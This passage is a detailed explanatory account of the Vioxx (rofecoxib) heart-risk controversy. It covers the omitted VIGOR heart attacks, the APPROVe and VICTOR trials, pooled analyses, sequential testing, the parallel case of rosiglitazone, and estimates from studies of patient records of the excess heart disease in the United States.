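The published VIGOR data on heart attacks ran to 10 February 2000, about a month before the cut-off for stomach events. The three extra heart attacks occurred between the two cut-offs.

The authors submitted their paper to the journal on 18 May 2000. A Merck memorandum of 5 July listed the three heart attacks, and Curfman and colleagues concluded from it that at least two of the authors knew about them at least two weeks before submitting the first of two revisions. The paper appeared on 23 November without them. The editors learned about the three heart attacks in 2001 but assumed that they had happened too late to include. They changed their minds in November 2005, when lawyers suing Merck obtained the memorandum. The editors also found from a computer diskette that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before it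 was submitted. Gregory Curfman, one of the three editors, told HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data* that a Merck editor had made the deletions. In December 2005 the journal published an expression of concern, a formal notice that readers should doubt part of a paper, and asked the authors for a correction.

They refused, arguing that the heart attacks came after a cut-off date Merck had fixed in advance and that including them would not have appreciably changed the risk estimates, according to CMAJ (2006), the Canadian Medical Association's journal. Claire Bombardier, the lead author, said that the trial's independent safety board had noticed a trend in cardiovascular events weeks before the trial closed. The board didn't tell the steering committee, because it was not recommending an early stop and did not want to reveal who was taking which drug. She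 said Merck wanted to follow the board's recommendations and chose the earlier date so that a committee would have time to check the heart events before the deadline. The academic authors later reviewed the matter and were satisfied that Merck had set the date before the three heart attacks happened.

Thomas Schnitzer, another of the academic authors, said in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* that the investigators outside Merck did not hear of the additional events until six months after publication. If so, the authors who knew of them in July 2000 were Merck employees.

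The authors had a point about the size of the overall risk. Including the three heart attacks raises the relative risk from 4.25 to 5 and barely changes the excess risk. Three was also about the number to expect, since the additional period contained about 383 patient-years of Vioxx use and the rate up to February predicts 2.8 heart attacks for that much use.

The defence is weaker for the paper's conclusion about which patients were at risk. Bombardier and colleagues had separated out the 4% of patients whose medical history meant that they should have been taking aspirin. These patients had 8 of the 17 published heart attacks on Vioxx and none of those on naproxen. Among the other patients, Bombardier and colleagues reported no significant difference, with 9 heart attacks on Vioxx against 4 on naproxen. All three omitted cases belonged to this lower-risk group, and including them makes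 the count 12 against 4, a relative risk of 3 (confidence interval 0.91 to 12.78). That increase narrowly misses statistical significance, but it is poor support for the idea that only high-risk patients were in danger. Curfman specifically identified this conclusion as one that the omission had changed.

The word "pre-specified" also needs care. The VIGOR paper states that the study design did not include a separate analysis of cardiovascular events; committees were checking them for a later pooled analysis. The cut-off therefore came before the three heart attacks but after the safety board had seen a trend. As a result, the trial counted its main benefit for longer than its main harm, and readers of the paper had no way to know. This does not show that Merck chose the date to hide anything, and nobody could have known which group the next heart attacks would fall in. When the journal reaffirmed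 its concern in March 2006, its editors called the choice of date an "untenable feature of trial design" and pointed out that the July 2000 memorandum already listed 47 clotting events on Vioxx and 20 on naproxen. A journal spokeswoman told CMAJ that this was the journal's third expression of concern about a study and the first time that authors had declined to correct or retract.

The FDA knew about the omitted heart attacks. Merck (2006) maintained that it had promptly disclosed the later events to the agency, and the FDA posted the full count on its website for its advisory committee's meeting of 8 February 2001. CMAJ reported that the Canadian drug reviewer James Wright repeated the figures in a newsletter and a journal article in 2002, and that he thought the *New England Journal* should have reacted a year earlier. (Five law firms in the Vioxx litigation had retained Wright as an expert.)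 HealthDay's *Vioxx Drama Echoes Earlier Concerns About Missing Data* says that the cardiologist Eric Topol also raised discrepancies in the data with Merck in 2001. The omission therefore cannot explain why the label did not change until April 2002. It may have affected doctors, who were more likely to read the journal than the FDA's briefing papers.

### APPROVe and the comparison with placebo

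APPROVe compared Vioxx with a placebo, which VIGOR had not done. It tested whether three years of Vioxx would stop polyps from returning in people who had had them removed from the large bowel. Because these people did not need a daily painkiller, the investigators could use a placebo. They enrolled 2,586 patients at 108 centres between February 2000 and November 2001. Of these, 1,287 took 25 mg of Vioxx a day, the highest dose recommended for long-term use, and 1,299 took the placebo. Outside committees that did not know which treatment each patient was taking checked every possible clotting event against set criteria.

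Bresalier and colleagues reported confirmed clotting events in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo in the trial, which stopped two months early. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). That is about one extra event for every 140 people treated with Vioxx for a year. Most of the difference came from heart attacks (21 against 9) and strokes caused by clots. Ten people died in each group.

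Naproxen could not explain this result, since nobody in the placebo group was taking it. The harm also appeared at half the dose used in VIGOR. Low-dose aspirin, which Merck had begun to allow in its trials after VIGOR, made no clear difference to the risk, though only about a fifth of the patients took it.

APPROVe did not rule out that naproxen protects the heart. In VIGOR, serious clotting events were about 2.4 times as common with Vioxx as with naproxen. If Vioxx multiplied the risk by 1.92, as in APPROVe, naproxen would have needed to prevent about a fifth of such events to explain the rest of the difference. For heart attacks alone, it would have needed to prevent about half. These figures are rough, because the two trials had different patients and the higher dose of Vioxx in VIGOR may well have done more harm. But they are consistent with Vioxx causing substantial harm and naproxen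 having a modest benefit.

### When the risk began

When Merck withdrew Vioxx, it said that the risk in APPROVe had appeared after 18 months of daily use. This implied that people who had taken the drug for only a year had not been harmed. It also supported the argument that VIGOR patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than those on naproxen because naproxen protected the heart, since no VIGOR patient was followed for more than 13 months.

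The claim that Vioxx becomes dangerous with long use came from splitting the trial in half after seeing the results. The first 18 months had 22 events on Vioxx and 20 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.18. The second 18 months had 24 and 6, a relative risk of 4.45. The rate on Vioxx rose modestly, from 1.33 to 1.71 per 100 patient-years, while the rate on placebo fell by two-thirds, from 1.13 to 0.38. There is no obvious reason for people in their sixties to become so much less prone to clots as they age. If the placebo rate had stayed the same, that group would have had about 18 events in the second half instead of 6, and the relative risk would have been about 1.5. Much of the difference between the two halves probably came from chance, because there were so few placebo events.

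The results from the first half of the trial did not show that Vioxx was safe. The confidence interval for those 18 months ran from 0.64 to 2.15, so the data were compatible with a doubling of risk from the start.

The paper supported its claim with a statistical test. The investigators estimated the relative risk with a Cox model, which assumes that the ratio between the two groups' rates stays the same throughout. They planned to test this assumption by checking whether the ratio changed with the logarithm of time. On a logarithmic scale, months 1 to 6 count as much as months 6 to 36, so late events have less influence. The investigators instead used ordinary time and reported that the ratio had changed (P = 0.01).

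In June 2006 the journal issued a correction. HealthDay reported that the correction acknowledged the wrong time scale and deleted the sentence saying that event rates were similar during the first 18 months. Citing a newly released report on the trial, the cardiologist Steven Nissen argued in an accompanying letter that the two groups began to diverge after four to six months.

The statistician Stephen Lagakos raised a different problem in the same issue of the journal. The analysis left out anything that happened to patients more than 14 days after they stopped their tablets, and more patients stopped Vioxx than placebo (32% against 25%). Some stopped for reasons connected with the heart. High blood pressure was the reason for 25 people on Vioxx and 7 on placebo. If the patients most likely to have a heart attack left the Vioxx group early, those who remained would be healthier on average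 than the original group, which could hide harm or shift its apparent timing.

The remedy was to keep following everyone after they stopped treatment. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), sought at least a year of follow-up after treatment and obtained it for 84% of participants. It used a somewhat different outcome: heart attacks, strokes, and deaths from cardiovascular, bleeding or unknown causes. There were 59 on Vioxx and 34 on placebo, a hazard ratio (a relative risk that takes account of timing) of 1.79, with a confidence interval from 1.17 to 2.73. The ratio did not change much over time. The investigators concluded that the data were compatible with a risk that began early and lasted for a year after treatment ended, though the increase in that final year was not statistically significant on its own.

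A smaller trial also pointed to early harm. VICTOR gave 25 mg of Vioxx or placebo to British patients after bowel cancer surgery, until the drug's withdrawal cut the trial short. *Rofecoxib and Cardiovascular Adverse Events in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* (Kerr, Dunn and colleagues, 2007) reports that patients on Vioxx had taken it for a median of only 7.4 months. Fifteen of them had confirmed clotting events, against 6 on placebo, for a relative risk of 2.66 (confidence interval 1.03 to 6.86). The events in the Vioxx group came after a median of 157 days of treatment. The evidence is thin, because only 21 patients had events. More people in the Vioxx group also had diabetes, and after adjustment for such differences the confidence interval included 1. Still, if the danger had started only at 18 months, VICTOR should have found almost no difference between the groups.

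### Why no heart trial was finished in time

The FDA's reviewers had wanted more evidence about Vioxx's effects on the heart before it went on sale, and VIGOR made the need much more pressing in 2000. Yet *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), which Merck wrote after the withdrawal, dates the protocol for a study of cardiovascular outcomes to 2002 in its list of activities. According to the law firm Saunders Lawyers' *Recall Timeline*, Merck executives had rejected a study of heart risks in May 2000 because "the implied message is not favorable". A law firm is not a neutral source, but the quotation fits Merck's interests, since a heart trial of a drug already selling well could do little for the company except confirm what it was telling doctors.

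Such a trial would have been small enough to run. Detecting the difference between APPROVe's rates of 0.78% and 1.50% a year would take about 3,400 patients in each group for one year, by the formula used earlier for a doubling from 1% to 2%. VIGOR had enrolled more than 8,000 patients in about six months, so a trial begun in late 2000 could plausibly have reported in 2002.

Choosing a comparator was harder, because people with painful arthritis will not take a placebo for a year and doctors would hesitate to ask them to. Merck could have compared Vioxx with both naproxen and another NSAID that had little effect on platelets. If Merck was right that naproxen was protective and Vioxx harmless, patients on Vioxx and on the other NSAID should have had similar numbers of heart attacks. That design would have tested this explanation directly, although it could not have measured Vioxx's risk compared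 with taking no drug.

Merck instead relied on placebo trials in people who might benefit from the drug in some other way. These were APPROVe, VICTOR and ViP, the last a planned six-year trial of prostate cancer prevention in more than 15,000 men. The same panel of experts was to check clotting events in all three so that researchers could combine the results. This approach was ethically easier and would have produced a lot of data, but the schedule depended on how slowly polyps and tumours grow. VICTOR recruited its first patient in April 2002 and had enrolled 2,434 of a planned 7,000 when Merck withdrew the drug.

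The FDA could not order a new trial of a drug already on sale, but it could require studies as a condition of an approval. Merck was seeking approval for a milder warning about stomach problems and for the use of Vioxx in rheumatoid arthritis. In 2002 the FDA approved the new use, and the revised label advised caution in patients with ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply. When Vioxx was withdrawn, no trial designed to measure heart risk had reported results.

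## Pooled trial results and when the risk could have been known

Patients in Merck's Vioxx trials had heart attacks from the late 1990s onward, but most of the trials recorded too few to reveal much on their own. Three teams combined the trials in meta-analyses, which pool results from several trials into one estimate, and a fourth team did something similar. The teams disagreed about whether the harm was visible by 2001.

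### How a cumulative analysis works

A cumulative meta-analysis repeats the calculation each time a new trial reports, to show what an analyst could have known on each date. The analyst first fixes rules for which trials to count and dates each one by when its results became available. For each trial, the analyst then calculates the relative risk and its uncertainty. The pooled estimate is a weighted average on a logarithmic scale, on which a doubling and a halving cancel out:

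ln(pooled relative risk) = Σ[weight × ln(relative risk)] ÷ Σ[weight]

A trial's weight is 1 divided by the variance of its result. For a rare harm, the variance is roughly 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of people harmed in the two groups. VIGOR had 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, which gives a variance of 0.3 and a weight of 3.3. A trial with two heart attacks in one group and one in the other has a variance of 1.5 and a weight of 0.67, so VIGOR counts five times as much. When results from another trial come out, the analyst adds its weighted result to the sum of weighted results and its weight to the sum of weights, then divides the first sum by the second again.

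Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the Vioxx trials in patients with arthritis or back pain and published the result in *The Lancet* five weeks after the withdrawal. Before VIGOR, these trials had recorded 16 heart attacks among 5,193 patients, with no sign of a difference between the groups. The P value, the probability of a difference at least as large if the drug has no effect, was 0.86. Adding VIGOR brought the total to 40 heart attacks and the P value down to 0.07. A six-week trial with four more heart attacks lowered it to 0.034. By the end of 2000 there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk of heart attack with Vioxx was 2.30 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Trials that reported in 2001 hardly changed this estimate.

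Jüni's team concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. But their estimate depends heavily on VIGOR, which supplied 24 of those 52 heart attacks. Subtracting VIGOR's terms from the final sums leaves a relative risk of about 1.6, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.8 to 3.2, so the other trials were compatible with anything from no harm to a tripling of the risk.

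### Four answers from overlapping trials

The earliest of the four analyses, *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, 2001), compared separate trials instead of pooling them. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the paper compared VIGOR's Vioxx patients with placebo patients from four trials of aspirin in people without heart disease. The annual heart attack rate was 0.74% on Vioxx and 0.52% on placebo (P = 0.04).

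This comparison was not randomised. VIGOR's patients all had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of a heart attack, as Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledged. VIGOR's naproxen patients had heart attacks at about 0.15% a year, so the same comparison with the aspirin trials would imply that naproxen prevented some 70% of them, which is implausible. Mukherjee and colleagues called a trial of heart risk "mandatory". A correspondent in *Cardiovascular Events and COX-2 Inhibitors* (2001), a set of letters replying to them, objected that the paper might discourage doctors from prescribing drugs that had reduced serious stomach complications.

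Merck's own pooled analysis appeared that November. *Cardiovascular thrombotic events in controlled, clinical trials of rofecoxib* (Konstam, 2001) covered 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients and compared Vioxx separately with placebo, naproxen and other NSAIDs. Only the comparison with naproxen showed a difference, which Konstam attributed to naproxen's effect on platelets.

Joseph Ross and colleagues published the last analysis in 2009, using patient-level data disclosed in lawsuits against Merck. All of them had worked for the plaintiffs in those lawsuits. They pooled 30 trials, all placebo-controlled, with a total of 20,152 participants.

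| Analysis | Trials | Comparator | Outcome | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | When harm was visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | VIGOR, two small Vioxx trials and one of celecoxib | Placebo groups from four aspirin trials | Heart attack | About 1.4 (0.74% against 0.52% a year) | Grounds for caution by February 2001 |
| Konstam | 23 Merck trials, with data to September 2000 | Placebo | Heart attack, stroke, or death from cardiovascular, bleeding or unknown causes | 0.84 (0.51 to 1.38) | Not visible |
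| | | NSAIDs other than naproxen | Same | 0.79 (0.40 to 1.55) | Not visible |
| | | Naproxen | Same | 1.69 (1.07 to 2.69) | Attributed to naproxen |
| Jüni and colleagues | 18 trials in arthritis and back pain | All three combined | Heart attack | 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33) | End of 2000 |
| Ross and colleagues | 30 trials | Placebo | Any clotting event, or death from any cause | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) | June 2001 |

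### Comparators and missing trials

Jüni's team got a clear result partly by combining all the comparators. When they separated the comparators, the relative risk of heart attack was 2.93 against naproxen, 1.55 against other NSAIDs and 1.04 against placebo (confidence interval 0.34 to 3.12). They attributed the variation to chance because a test for a difference between the three gave a P value of 0.41. But with only 64 heart attacks in total, that test could easily have missed a real difference. For Vioxx against placebo alone, their data showed no more sign of harm than Merck's did.

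They had a second argument for combining the comparators. Eleven studies of patients outside trials suggested that naproxen reduced heart attacks by about 14%. An effect of that size would reduce VIGOR's fivefold difference only to 4.3-fold. If those studies were right, most of the difference in VIGOR came from Vioxx or from chance.

The teams also used different trials. Merck's analysis included the interim results from the Alzheimer's trials, which showed slightly fewer clotting events on Vioxx than on placebo. Jüni's team left out patients with Alzheimer's disease and those at risk of bowel polyps. *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* (2005), a commentary in the Norwegian Medical Association's journal, reports that Sweden's medicines agency criticised the *Lancet* paper for omitting relevant data. The agency held that no controlled data had shown a difference between Vioxx and placebo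 before Merck received the APPROVe results.

Merck could have run Ross's analysis in 2001, but independent researchers lacked the data until the lawsuits. Jüni's team found 32 trials that otherwise qualified but had to drop 14 because no cardiovascular data were available. Ross's team had six unpublished trials, which accounted for 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe, according to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*

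### Which events to count

Even within a single trial, the result depends on which outcome is counted. *VIGOR Serious CV thrombotic events Three Different Endpoints*, a presentation slide, gives the number of VIGOR patients with events under three definitions. The last column is the first count divided by the second.

| Definition | Vioxx | Naproxen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clotting events as the trial's doctors reported them | 64 | 32 | 2.0 |
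| Clotting events that a committee confirmed | 45 | 19 | 2.4 |
| Merck's combined outcome for pooled analyses | 35 | 18 | 1.9 |

The ratio for heart attacks alone was 5. Merck's combined outcome also includes strokes, which were about equally common with and without Vioxx in Jüni's trials (relative risk 1.02). When Jüni's team switched from heart attacks to a similar combined outcome, the relative risk fell from 2.24 to 1.55. A broad outcome includes more events, which reduces the effect of chance, but it can also hide a harm that mainly affects one of its components.

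Merck's early arthritis trials predated the committees that checked events. In its 2005 briefing, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*, the company said it chose heart attacks, strokes and certain deaths as its outcome because committees usually confirmed such events when they did check them. It also said it chose this outcome before pooling the data.

Deaths probably explain much of the gap between Merck's and Ross's results. In the Alzheimer's trials, 36 patients died while taking Vioxx or shortly afterwards, compared with 19 on placebo. Ross's team counted deaths from any cause, so their outcome would include all of these. Merck's combined outcome included deaths only if they were from cardiovascular, bleeding or unknown causes, and according to the briefing, no particular cause stood out among the extra deaths. Confirmed clotting events in the same trials were about as common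 on Vioxx as on placebo (relative risk 1.01, confidence interval 0.67 to 1.53).

In a letter to the *Irish Times*, *'Nothing is more important than patient safety'*, Merck spokesman Ron Rogers complained that Ross's team had ignored the committees' verdicts and had counted electrocutions, infections and injuries, as well as events long after patients had stopped treatment. He said that Merck's own analyses, regularly updated with outside experts and regulators, had shown no increase in risk over placebo before APPROVe.

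Some of this criticism is fair, since Ross's outcome includes deaths unrelated to clotting. But in a randomised trial, those deaths should occur about equally in both groups, which pulls the relative risk towards 1. They can create a false increase only by chance. There is also little evidence that unchecked reports exaggerated the danger. In VIGOR, the committee's checks raised the ratio. In Jüni's analysis, trials with an outside committee had a relative risk of 3.88, compared with 0.79 for the rest, although VIGOR probably accounts for much of that difference.

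Merck was also monitoring the drug, as Rogers said. It updated its pooled analysis in 2001, 2002 and 2003, and the last version covered more than 32,000 patients. By then the Alzheimer's trials showed fewer clotting events on Vioxx during the first 18 months and more later. According to the briefing, Merck attributed this to chance, because the overall relative risk was 1.01 and the pooled data showed no such pattern. In September 2004 the company cited a similar pattern in APPROVe as evidence that the risk began after 18 months.

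The placebo data available to Merck were good evidence against a danger as large as VIGOR had suggested, but much weaker evidence against a smaller one. The confidence intervals of both the 2001 analysis and the final Alzheimer's results included a one-third increase in risk. At the placebo rate in APPROVe, that increase would mean about 2,600 extra clotting events for every million people treated for a year. Patients outside trials were often already at higher risk. Jüni's team calculated that Vioxx would cause one heart attack for every 556 people treated for a year in trials like those they pooled, but one for every 70 among users in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes.

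### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Rerunning an analysis whenever new data arrive makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a drug is harmless and an analyst raises an alarm whenever the P value falls below 0.05. The chance of a false alarm is 5% with one look at the data, about 14% with five evenly spaced looks, and 19% with ten. Ten separate experiments would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is lower for repeated looks because each one reuses the earlier data, but it keeps rising with each additional look.

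A sequential stopping rule keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same strict threshold at every look, which for four looks is a P value of 0.018. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a rule that is extremely strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. The table compares both rules' thresholds with the four results that Ross's team reported.

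| Data up to | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | P value | O'Brien–Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) | 0.07 | 0.00005 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) | Below 0.001 | 0.043 |

The claim that Merck could have known more than three years early is based on the June 2001 result, which fails both rules. The April 2002 result is almost exactly at the threshold. Only the last result clearly passes, but it includes APPROVe, so it cannot show what Merck could have known before that trial. The P value in Jüni's analysis fell from 0.010 at the end of 2000 to 0.007 during 2001, below the roughly 0.008 that Pocock's rule would require for an analysis with 16 steps.

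These comparisons are approximate because the thresholds assume that information arrives in equal amounts, whereas the width of Ross's confidence intervals implies about seven times as much information in June 2001 as six months earlier. That increase also explains how the estimate could drop from 2.18 to 1.35, since the first figure came from too few events to measure the size of the risk precisely.

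A regulator can act on weaker evidence for some responses than for others. Statisticians developed these rules mainly to stop researchers from declaring too early that a treatment works. Committees overseeing trials often accept weaker evidence of harm, because a false alarm may do less harm than leaving people on a dangerous drug. Vioxx relieved pain, and patients had other painkillers to choose from. Together, the pooled results of 2001 and VIGOR justified a prominent warning and a trial of heart risk. They were weaker grounds for withdrawal, because Merck's own comparison with placebo suggested a lower risk.

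Soon after the withdrawal, Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom (2004), in *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, similarly argued that large enough trials had not provided conclusive evidence, but that regulators should have had a system for following up the first suspicion. Karha and Topol (2004), in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*, were harsher. Topol was one of the three cardiologists who had asked for a heart trial in 2001, and they wrote that Merck had responded by calling the evidence flawed and a thorough evaluation unnecessary.

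### Rosiglitazone

Steven Nissen, another of the three, pooled trials again in 2007, this time of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. The FDA had approved it in May 1999, the same month as Vioxx. Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials, many of them from a website where the company had posted results after a legal settlement with New York State. They had only summary figures, so they could not check individual cases or see when heart attacks had happened.

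The pooled trials recorded 86 heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 72 in the comparison groups. The odds ratio was 1.43 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98), which is almost the same as the relative risk for a harm this rare. Adding up all the patients as if they had been in one large trial would have misleadingly suggested no harm, with heart attacks in 0.55% of those on rosiglitazone and 0.59% of the others. This is because many trials put more patients on rosiglitazone than on the comparator, and background risk varied between trials. A meta-analysis avoids this problem by comparing patients within each trial before combining the results.

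The main statistical dispute was over how to handle trials with one heart attack or none. Nissen and Wolski used the Peto method, which compares the number of events on the drug with the number expected if it had no effect. Suppose a trial has 200 patients on the drug and 100 on a comparator, and the only heart attack is in the drug group. The Peto odds ratio is 4.5. A common alternative adds 0.5 to each group's counts of patients with and without a heart attack, which gives an odds ratio of 1.5. If nobody has a heart attack, the Peto method leaves the trial out, while the alternative gives an odds ratio of 0.5. The drug then appears to halve the risk only because its group is larger. Corrections scaled to the size of each group avoid this.

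George Diamond, Leon Bax and Sanjay Kaul reanalysed the trials in 2007, applying several corrections and adding the trials in which no events occurred. Their odds ratios were lower and no longer statistically significant. The original result was therefore fragile, but it was not the only evidence of risk. In 2006, GlaxoSmithKline had given the FDA its own pooled analysis of patient-level data, which found a relative risk of 1.31 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.70) for a broader group of heart problems caused by poor blood supply.

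In July 2007, the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart problems caused by reduced blood flow, and 22 to 1 to keep it on sale. The agency added a boxed warning about heart failure in August. In November it added heart attacks to the box but described the evidence as inconclusive.

Rosiglitazone, unlike Vioxx, already had a trial of cardiovascular outcomes under way. RECORD randomly assigned 4,447 patients to add either rosiglitazone or another standard diabetes drug to their treatment. In 2009 its investigators reported 321 cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions in the rosiglitazone group and 323 in the other group. But doctors and patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone, which could have influenced the events they reported, and an FDA reviewer found cases he thought had been handled in the drug's favour.

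Nissen and Wolski updated their analysis in 2010 with 56 trials, including RECORD, and the odds ratio for heart attacks fell to 1.28 (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63). That September, the FDA announced that it would limit new prescriptions to patients whose blood sugar other medicines could not control. On the same day, the EMA, which had largely the same evidence, recommended suspending the drug across the European Union.

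The FDA also ordered an independent re-examination of RECORD. Researchers at Duke University reviewed the trial's records and in 2013 reported a relative risk of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.78 to 1.17) for cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke combined, and 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59) for heart attack alone. The combined result was reassuring, but the interval for heart attack still included both no effect and the 1.43 reported in 2007.

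The FDA lifted most of the restrictions on rosiglitazone in November 2013, citing the re-examined trial, and ended the restricted-use programme in December 2015. The drug did not return to the European market.

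## Studies of patient records

Insurers and medical practices recorded Vioxx prescriptions and subsequent heart attacks from the drug's first months on sale. Researchers could use these records to compare users with non-users without recruiting anyone, and the records covered older and sicker people than the trials did. But doctors had chosen who took the drug rather than assigning it at random, so every comparison was open to confounding.

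### Three designs

A cohort study follows people who take a drug and people who don't, and compares the rates of harm in the two groups. Researchers count both harms and person-years, so they can calculate the excess risk as well as the relative risk. They reduce confounding by matching the groups or adjusting for differences between them, but they can only account for differences that appear in the records. Comparing the drug's users with people taking another drug for the same complaint also helps, because those people usually resemble the users more closely than people taking nothing do.

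A nested case-control study examines only part of a cohort. Researchers take everyone who had a heart attack (the cases) and match each one with a few people of the same age and sex who had not had one by that date (the controls). They then compare how many in each group were taking the drug. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases and 250 of 4,000 controls were taking it. The odds ratio is (100 ÷ 900) ÷ (250 ÷ 3,750), or 1.67, which estimates the relative risk that the full cohort would have given. Matching removes confounding by age, sex and date, but researchers must still adjust for other confounders, as in a cohort study. The main advantage is the smaller workload, which lets a team check 5,000 histories more closely than it could check a million.

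A case-crossover study includes only people who had the harm, such as a heart attack, and compares each person's use of the drug just before it with their use in an earlier period. Traits that stay the same, such as genes, sex and lifelong smoking, cancel out even if no doctor recorded them. Changes between the two periods can still distort the comparison. If an arthritis flare leads someone to take a painkiller and also raises their risk of a heart attack that month, the painkiller will appear to have caused the heart attack.

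### Vioxx studies from 2002 to 2005

In 2002 Wayne Ray and colleagues published a cohort study of people aged 50 to 84 in Tennessee's Medicaid programme. *A Modern Day Faustus* (Wiese, 2002), a commentary for doctors, reports that new users taking more than 25 mg of Vioxx a day had 1.93 times the risk of serious heart disease of people taking no NSAID (confidence interval 1.1 to 3.4). Among all high-dose users, including those already taking the drug when the study began, the ratio was 1.70 and the interval just included 1. New users make a fairer comparison because long-term users have already got through their first months on the drug without a heart attack. The risk was not significantly higher for people taking celecoxib, older NSAIDs or lower doses of Vioxx.

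Wiese warned that doctors had probably tried ibuprofen first and switched to a COX-2 inhibitor when it failed, so these patients may already have had worse inflammation and a higher risk. Patients with kidney disease or a history of bleeding may also have gone straight to the newer drugs. This is a reasonable objection, but it applies equally to celecoxib, whose users had no raised risk. The commentary's estimate of one additional event for every 500 patients on high doses is less sound, because it comes from event rates of 1.3% in non-users and 1.1% in high-dose users, and the rate is lower in the users. A relative risk of 1.93 on a background rate of 1.3% a year would mean about one extra event a year for every 80 people treated.

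Two case-control studies then compared Vioxx directly with celecoxib. *Relationship between selective cyclooxygenase-2 inhibitors and acute myocardial infarction in older adults* (Solomon et al., 2004), published about five months before the withdrawal, matched 10,895 Americans aged 65 or over who had had heart attacks with four controls each. For *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham et al., 2005), David Graham, a drug safety official at the FDA, worked with researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan with more than six million members. They drew 8,143 cases from a cohort of 1.4 million people who had taken an NSAID between 1999 and 2001.

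| Study | Comparator | Relative risk at up to 25 mg a day | Relative risk above 25 mg a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | No NSAID | No significant increase | 1.93 (1.1 to 3.4), new users |
| Solomon and colleagues | Celecoxib at a corresponding dose | 1.21 (1.01 to 1.44) | 1.70 (1.07 to 2.71) |
| Graham and colleagues | Celecoxib at any dose | 1.47 (0.99 to 2.17) | 3.58 (1.27 to 10.11) |

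All three studies found the higher risk at the higher dose, as expected if the drug was responsible. Confounding could produce the same pattern if doctors gave the largest doses to the sickest patients. The figure of 3.58 is also very uncertain, because it is based on only 10 cases and 8 controls taking high doses.

Graham's team reported an odds ratio of 1.59 for Vioxx against celecoxib in the Kaiser study, but part of that result came from the choice of comparator. Against people who had stopped taking NSAIDs at least two months earlier, the odds ratio was 1.34 for Vioxx at all doses (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.82) and 0.84 for celecoxib (0.67 to 1.04). Dividing the first by the second gives 1.59. Later trials suggest that celecoxib did not protect the heart. If so, 1.34 may be closer to the effect of taking Vioxx instead of nothing.

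The Kaiser records did not reliably show who smoked or took low-dose aspirin, so the researchers telephoned a random sample of controls, and 817 took part. Vioxx users smoked no more than the others and took aspirin about as often, so smoking and aspirin are unlikely explanations. However, only 81 of the people interviewed were taking Vioxx.

The study also provided evidence on Merck's explanation of VIGOR, that naproxen had protected the heart. Naproxen users had slightly higher odds of serious heart disease than people who had stopped taking NSAIDs (odds ratio 1.14, confidence interval 1.00 to 1.30). The studies that Jüni's team cited had suggested modest protection, so the question was not settled.

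Both case-control studies contradicted the claim that the danger began after 18 months. The Kaiser patients on Vioxx had taken it for an average of about 113 days before their heart attacks or sudden deaths. Solomon and colleagues found a relative risk of 1.40 in the first 30 days, 1.38 from day 31 to day 90, and 0.96 (0.72 to 1.25) after that. The most susceptible patients may no longer have been taking the drug after 90 days, so the last figure does not show that long use was safe.

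### How many Americans were harmed

The Kaiser paper also contained the best-known estimate of the damage: 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease in the United States while Vioxx was on sale. The calculation, made separately for each dose, is

excess cases = person-years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1).

American pharmacies dispensed about 106.7 million prescriptions for Vioxx, 17.6% of them for high doses. Graham's team took the relative risks from Merck's trials instead of their own study, using 5 for high doses (from VIGOR) and 2 for standard doses (from APPROVe). Their background heart attack rates, 7.9 and 12.4 per 1,000 person-years, came from two other studies of NSAID users.

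Assuming that each prescription lasted 25 days reproduces the published range and gives 7.3 million person-years, about 1.3 million of them at high doses. At the lower background rate, high doses account for roughly 41,000 excess cases and standard doses for 48,000, so almost half of the excess cases come from fewer than a fifth of the prescriptions.

The table keeps the same amount of use and changes the other assumptions.

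| Relative risks (high dose, standard dose) | Background rate per 1,000 person-years | Excess cases |
|---|---|---|
| Merck's trials (5 and 2) | 7.9 to 12.4 | 88,000 to 138,000 |
| Kaiser, against celecoxib (3.58 and 1.47) | 7.9 to 12.4 | 49,000 to 76,000 |
| Kaiser, against past NSAID use (3.00 and 1.23) | 7.9 to 12.4 | 31,000 to 49,000 |
| Solomon's study, against celecoxib (1.70 and 1.21) | 7.9 to 12.4 | 17,000 to 27,000 |
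| Merck's trials (5 and 2) | 3.5, the rate in the whole Kaiser cohort | About 40,000 |
| Merck's trials (5 and 2) | 1.45, the median in trial control groups | About 16,000 |

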